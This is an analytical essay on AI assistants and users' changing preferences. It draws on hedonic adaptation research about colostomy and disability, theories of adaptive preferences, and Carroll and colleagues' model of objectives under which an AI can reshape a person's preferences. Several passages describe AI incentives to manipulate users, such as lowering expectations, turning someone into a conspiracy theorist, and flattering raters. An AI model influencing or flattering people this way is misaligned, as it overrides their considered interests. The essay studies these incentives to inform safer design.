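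Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra answered 28.5% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Search and memory tools didn't solve the problem either, because a conversation about a promotion may contain no words that connect it to a preference for direct advice.

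People can usually make these inferences. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, at least two agreed with the intended answer on 87% of 60 sampled questions. But the users were invented, and a language model had written the changes in their preferences.

The researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often a life event should change a simulated user's preferences. They asked each person about preferences that an upcoming event might affect. Only 17.5% of the events came with a large change, defined as a shift of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six preferences the person had listed. Some of those shifts may have come from people answering inconsistently. An assistant that changed its style every time a user mentioned a new job would therefore often be wrong, and it would do better to ask the user.

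HorizonBench also includes an event that the assistant can notice. A user who has tired of the same cheerful greeting may have no such event to report, and may never say so.

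## Arguments over whose evaluation should count

An assistant that detected every change in a user's preferences would still have to decide which preferences to serve. This is hardest when the user would judge the same outcome differently before and after getting used to it. Both judgements can be sincere, and collecting more judgements of either kind won't show which should count.

Disability is the standard example. Some bowel operations leave patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste empties into a bag. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) reports that patients with colostomies have moods similar to other people's. But when researchers asked patients to imagine having 120 months to live, the median patient would have given up 18 of them to spend the rest with normal bowel function. That puts the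 value of life with a colostomy at (120 − 18) / 120 = 0.85, where 1 is life without one and 0 is death. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys, though the moods they reported when prompted at random over a week were only slightly worse than healthy people's.

The panel studies found that adaptation to disability is often incomplete, but the puzzle remains, because these patients choose as if their condition matters a great deal even though their moods suggest it matters little.

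One reason to trust people who have recovered from a condition is that they have lived both with and without it. *Misremembering colostomies?* surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom now had normal bowel function again, and 567 members of the public. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did. They may have been recalling a theory about how bad colostomies are rather than their own experience. Although former patients and the public agree, both are judging from the position of someone who doesn't have a colostomy.

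No one evaluates a health condition from a neutral position. *It must be awful for them* points out that mild lung disease looks like an improvement to someone with moderate lung disease and like a loss to someone with healthy lungs.

### Trusting experience

In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explore judging policies by how people feel rather than by what they choose, because choices rest on poor forecasts of feelings. People underestimate how much they will adapt, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. A healthy man who imagines having a colostomy thinks about the bag, while a patient may spend most of the day thinking about work and lunch. In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, Dolan and Kahneman (2008) apply the same distinction between feelings and preferences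 to medicine, where economists usually rely on preferences.

Experience also provides a common measure when preferences change. An addict and a non-addict want different things, but an AI could still compare how they feel.

The choice of measure can decide who gets treatment. Suppose a hospital's AI can either prevent a colostomy for someone with ten years to live or give another patient one extra year of life. The median patient would give up 1.5 of those ten years to avoid a colostomy, so an AI using that figure would prevent it. If it went by patients' mood instead, preventing the colostomy would be worth almost nothing, and it would choose the extra year. Loewenstein and Ubel object that a government using mood alone might see little reason to prevent paraplegia.

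Researchers considered whether patients' good moods were a measurement artifact. In one check, they phoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half that the call came from their clinic, and the other half only that it came from a university. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction, so patients didn't seem to be overstating their happiness to their doctors. In another, patients with diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff and an unpleasant boss, much as healthy people did. If patients rated their own illness highly because they used the scale differently, they should have rated the other misfortunes higher too.

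Forecasting errors don't seem to explain the whole conflict either. Asking healthy people to think about how their feelings had faded after past events, good and bad, made them expect a better life with paraplegia or an amputation. In a later experiment, though, the same exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life people would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. The exercise may have been too brief to change such a serious choice, but the result suggests that people want to avoid disability for reasons other than the misery they expect.

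In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients after surgery that left some with a permanent opening in the abdomen and others with one that surgeons might later reverse. Over six months, average ratings on the 0-to-10 ladder rose from 5.32 to 6.89 in the permanent group and fell from 5.50 to 5.29 in the reversible group. Hope of a cure may have kept the second group from adapting. An AI that maximized six-month ratings would favour making the operation irreversible, which almost no patient would choose.

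Those averages come from only 19 patients with permanent operations and 14 with reversible ones, and the patients weren't randomly assigned. The study also excluded patients' ratings after a reversal, when the benefit of a reversible operation would appear. Smith and colleagues don't recommend permanent operations, and they note that momentary moods might have shown a different pattern from these life evaluations.

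### Trusting informed choice

If people sometimes choose badly because they lack information, one remedy is to inform them and then respect what they choose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers a similar target for AI, which is to do what a person would want it to do if she were better informed. It describes several problems with following revealed choices instead, including that people want things that harm them and that their preferences adapt to their circumstances.

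Choices can also reflect concerns that mood ratings miss. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which people compared two patients who both spent their last 30 days in intensive care, one with worse care, such as more pain or less support for the family. Three quarters of respondents would, in at least one scenario, shorten a healthy life to get better care at the end, and the median trade was more than seven months. If a life were worth only the sum of its moments, no improvement in mood during a single month could justify giving up that much healthy life.

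But informing people is difficult. In another study, people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Each cured 80% of patients without complications. The other 20% died with the first operation, while with the second, 16% died and 4% survived with one of four complications, such as a colostomy. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each complication to death, which should have made the second operation better for them, but most chose the first.

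Researchers who tried to talk people out of this choice had little success. They also relied on their own view that the choice was wrong, so "informed" can come to mean "agrees with the person providing the information". People who hear about a treatment's risks before its benefits also choose differently from those who hear the benefits first. No one has found a way to make a healthy person appreciate what it is like to live with a colostomy after getting used to it.

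Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither experience nor choice is enough. They would tell patients how people with each condition feel from day to day, then let them decide on whatever grounds they like. For public policy, they suggest giving the same information to a random sample of citizens, who would discuss it at length and make proposals.

Relying on informed choice works best when the facts change people's minds or confirm what they already thought. It doesn't remove the original disagreement, because people must still choose at a particular time. A woman could understand all the evidence the week before her operation and accept a risky cure, then understand it equally well two years later and refuse it.

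### Sour grapes

The patient who would give up 18 months still wants a cure, even though her mood has recovered. In other cases the wish fades too. An adaptive preference is one a person forms by getting used to what is available, including deprivation. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster described one kind as "sour grapes", after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. Elster's idea doesn't depend on whether grapes are good for foxes. A fox who deliberately cultivated a taste for blackberries would be different, because he would have chosen the change.

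In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes the objection that adaptive preferences are not autonomous from one made by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen and Nussbaum worry that deprived people may resign themselves to very little to avoid constant frustration, in which case their contentment is not evidence that they have enough. Nussbaum, who returned to the subject in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), would look instead at people's *capabilities*, the important things they are able to do and be.

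The two objections can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a colostomy patient says she no longer cares about swimming. Elster's objection applies if she stopped caring because she assumed she could never swim again, but not if she thought about it and took up painting. In either case, someone concerned with capabilities would ask whether she could swim if she wanted to.

A man born deaf who declines a hearing implant is harder to classify. He may never have wanted to hear, and he may value belonging to a community that uses sign language. If an AI labelled his preference adaptive just because most hearing people would hate to lose their hearing, it would be assuming that their evaluation should count over his, which is the question in dispute.

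*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* describes how theories of wellbeing often deal with adaptation by setting stricter tests for which desires count, which makes it easier for a government to override what people actually want. An AI might use such a test to justify overruling its users about almost anything.

One reply is that offering people a capability doesn't force them to use it. A hospital can offer a reversal operation to a contented patient and accept her refusal. But the hospital still has to decide how much to spend on an option she says she doesn't want. Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would leave such questions to democratic deliberation, so that the people affected help decide which deprivations matter. A developer could use that approach to set an AI's general rules, but not to decide what the AI should tell a particular patient tonight.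 Breakey also notes that few writers would ignore adaptive preferences altogether.

### When getting used to something is appropriate

Gregory (2026), in *Take in Your Hen*, argues that adaptation need not involve a mistake. Emotions can fit their objects or fail to, as when fear fits a spreading cancer but not a house spider. If happiness should match how good a person's circumstances are, a patient whose mood recovers while her condition stays the same seems to have been mistaken either before or after the recovery.

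Gregory replies that happiness has a maximum but circumstances can always get better, so no fixed rule for matching happiness to circumstances works. If only paradise warranted great happiness, nobody alive should feel more than slightly happy. If a fourteenth-century labourer's life were enough to warrant near-maximum happiness, most people today should be almost ecstatic, and a divorce should barely change how they feel. He concludes that how good circumstances must be to warrant a given level of happiness should depend on what is realistic for the person.

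In his example, clean drinking water makes a person's circumstances good to degree 4. Someone who has never had it should be 80% happy when it arrives, but perhaps only 55% happy once it is commonplace. These figures fit the curve

happiness = 100 × (1 − e^(−g/L))

where g is how good the circumstances are and L sets the scale. L is 2.5 when the water arrives and 5 later on. If L had stayed at 2.5, an improvement in g from 10 to 20 would raise happiness by less than 2 points. With L at 5, it raises happiness by about 12. Getting used to the water leaves the person room to respond to further good news.

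The same reasoning applies to misfortune. Someone with arthritis should be sad about it for a while, then less so even though the arthritis is still bad, because otherwise she could hardly respond to anything worse. This differs from rescaling because the feeling itself changes.

Gregory argues that some adaptation is *appropriate*. He thinks it should happen fairly quickly, though not instantly, because someone who stayed near maximum happiness after one piece of good news could hardly respond to the next. Rayo and Becker made a similar argument, but to explain why adaptation might have evolved. Gregory leaves open the exact pace and what should set the scale. If the scale depends on what is realistic, a very poor person's contentment might also be appropriate. Sen and Nussbaum could accept this and still deny that her contentment shows her circumstances are good.

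### What a reward model would record

These positions require different training data, even for the same patient. The table assumes that she answers like the median patient.

| Position | What the reward model would record | What it would learn about her colostomy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust experience | Her mood at random times of day | It costs her almost nothing |
| Trust informed choice | What she would give up for a cure once she knows how patients feel | It costs her about 15% of her remaining life |
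| Combine the two | Both, kept separate, with her informed choice deciding her own treatment | It hardly affects her mood, but she has other reasons to want a cure |
| Discount adaptive preferences | What she is able to do, and how her wishes changed | It costs her whatever it prevents, even if she has stopped minding |
| Treat adaptation as fitting | Her mood, with a record of what she has got used to | Her mood can't show how bad it is |

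A developer who merged the first two records into a single score would lose the most useful information. Suppose a colostomy has a loss of 0 when measured by mood and 15 when measured by choice. Its average of 7.5 would be the same as that of a condition with a loss of 7.5 on both measures, though the two conditions call for different help. Better pain relief might improve the mood of a patient with the other condition, while the colostomy patient may need an operation or a way to swim again.

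### When the AI can change the person

An AI that talks to a patient every day may affect how she adapts. Carroll and colleagues model this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual framework for reinforcement learning, an AI's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In the dynamic version, its actions can also change θ, the person's state of mind, and each θ has its own reward function. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best under the reward function of every θ she could reach.

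Suppose a woman has just had a colostomy, and an AI must choose one plan and keep to it for ten months. It can help her pursue a gruelling treatment that might restore normal function, encourage her to accept her condition, or do nothing. The invented scores below show how she would rate a month of each plan.

| Plan | Before she adapts | After she adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | +2 | −2 |
| Acceptance | −3 | +4 |
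| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

After adapting, the patient would still like a cure but no longer thinks this treatment is worth the trouble. She adapts after five months if the AI does nothing, and after one month with encouragement. The hope of a cure keeps her from adapting at all.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could maximize. The table gives each plan's total over the ten months, except in the "myopic" row, which covers only the first month.

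| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Treatment | Acceptance | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Her first self's, for every month | **20** | −30 | 0 |
| Real-time | Her current self's, month by month | 20 | **33** | 0 |
| Final | Her last self's, for every month | 20 | **40** | 0 |
| Natural shifts | That of the self she would have been without the AI | 0 | **5** | 0 |
| Myopic | Her current self's, ignoring the future | **2** | −3 | 0 |
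| Privileged | One self's, which the designer picks | **20** or −20 | −30 or **40** | 0 |
| Constrained real-time | Her current self's, but the AI may not alter how she adapts | Not allowed | Not allowed | **0** |
| ParetoUD | Every self's; none may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Not allowed | Not allowed | **0** |

The first six objectives all lead the AI to influence her. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how she would have changed without the AI, so encouragement, which speeds up her adaptation, and treatment, which prevents it, both count. The last two objectives lead the AI to leave her alone, which avoids the risk but gives her no help.

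Serving the initial self can hold her to her original wishes even after they change. If she adapted anyway, perhaps after meeting other patients, the AI would keep pushing a treatment she no longer wanted. Serving the initial self can also make a later self miserable. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial self would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

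The real-time objective creates a different incentive, similar to the incentive to lower people's expectations. The AI accepts a bad first month because her adapted self is easier to please. If it planned only three months ahead, treatment would score higher, 6 to 5, but over four months acceptance scores higher, 9 to 8. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that when there are two possible selves and the change is permanent, an AI that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to bring about the change if the new self's long-run average reward can be higher than the old one's.

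Planning only a short way ahead isn't safe either. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less, so a short-sighted recommender would choose it, while one that planned further ahead might not.

Existing systems resemble several of these objectives. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time are close to the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Learning someone's preferences once and then training an AI on them for long conversations is closer to the initial objective. Carroll and colleagues compare standard chatbot training to the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

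Of the eight, ParetoUD is the most cautious one that still allows influence. It permits a plan only if every self the person could become would find it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the permitted plans, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that doing nothing always passes this test, so in practice the AI would often do nothing.

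How often ParetoUD would choose treatment depends on how much the selves disagree. If the treatment were easier and her adapted self scored it at +1, its totals would be 20 and 10, and ParetoUD would choose it. The real colostomy data are consistent with some agreement of this kind. The median current patient would give up a year of life for a cure, and former patients and the public valued life with a colostomy even less. But if an AI could lead her into hundreds of states of mind, she would have to approve of the cure in all of them, and her disapproval in a single unusual one could block it.

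The mathematics also can't determine whether an influence is legitimate. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob is horrified by the prospect beforehand and pleased afterwards, the same pattern as when someone is encouraged to accept a colostomy. Most people would judge the two cases differently because of what the AI says and whether it is true, but the scores include neither. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult moral judgements about influence. They add that people often help each other acceptably without a complete theory of how to do it.

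### Approval on reflection

One such judgement is that an AI may influence people in ways they would approve of if they thought about it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to reliance on AI. The document sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training but acknowledges that the models may not always live up to it. Reliance is acceptable under this standard if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on the AI in that way. For example, giving code to someone who asks for it is fine, since she may not want to learn to write it, but it may not be fine if she has said she wants to improve her programming.

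The constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about someone's wellbeing is. People go back to such friends because the friendship adds to their lives, not out of compulsion. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to avoid paternalism.

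A reward model trained only on how often people return couldn't apply this standard, because people return both to a friend and to a compulsion. It would need their considered judgements of their own use, but the passage on reliance doesn't specify *when* they should reflect. Suppose the woman with the colostomy talks to an AI every evening. In the first week she might say she would hate to depend on it, and after three months she might say it has been a great comfort. She could have learned something about herself, or the habit could have changed her standards.

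Kanwal and Tran choose a time. They want an AI to maximize its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, within limits on how it may change her. One limit is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is her state of mind at the end, and D is how dissatisfied she then is with it. D is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. In the ten-month example, acceptance easily passes this test, because the self it produces prefers it to both other plans. Used alone, the test therefore has the same weakness as the final objective, and Kanwal and Tran include a separate limit on manipulation. The test would still catch some failures. If an AI had talked her out of an easy cure that her adapted self also wanted, she would be dissatisfied at the end.

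Another safeguard in the constitution concerns how the AI influences people. It draws on the common view that flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation are harmful, and that honesty and support for someone's growth show real care. Elster similarly looked at how a preference formed rather than what it was for. An AI following this approach could tell the woman about other patients' experiences and introduce her to a swimming group, but it could not exaggerate the risks of surgery to help her settle down, even if she would later be grateful.

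Asking people to reflect also produces some noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had 404 people decide in at least three sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. If someone picks the answer she usually rejects 10% of the time by chance, two of her answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) even if her values haven't changed.

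A reward model based on reflection would therefore need several judgements from each person, with a record of when the person made each one and what the AI had said beforehand. The woman could judge her evening conversations in the first week, after three months, and again after a few weeks without them. If she approved each time, the AI would have good reason to continue. If she approved only while using it, her approval might result from the habit. Her view after the break could also be wrong because, like the former patients, she might misremember how much the conversations had helped.
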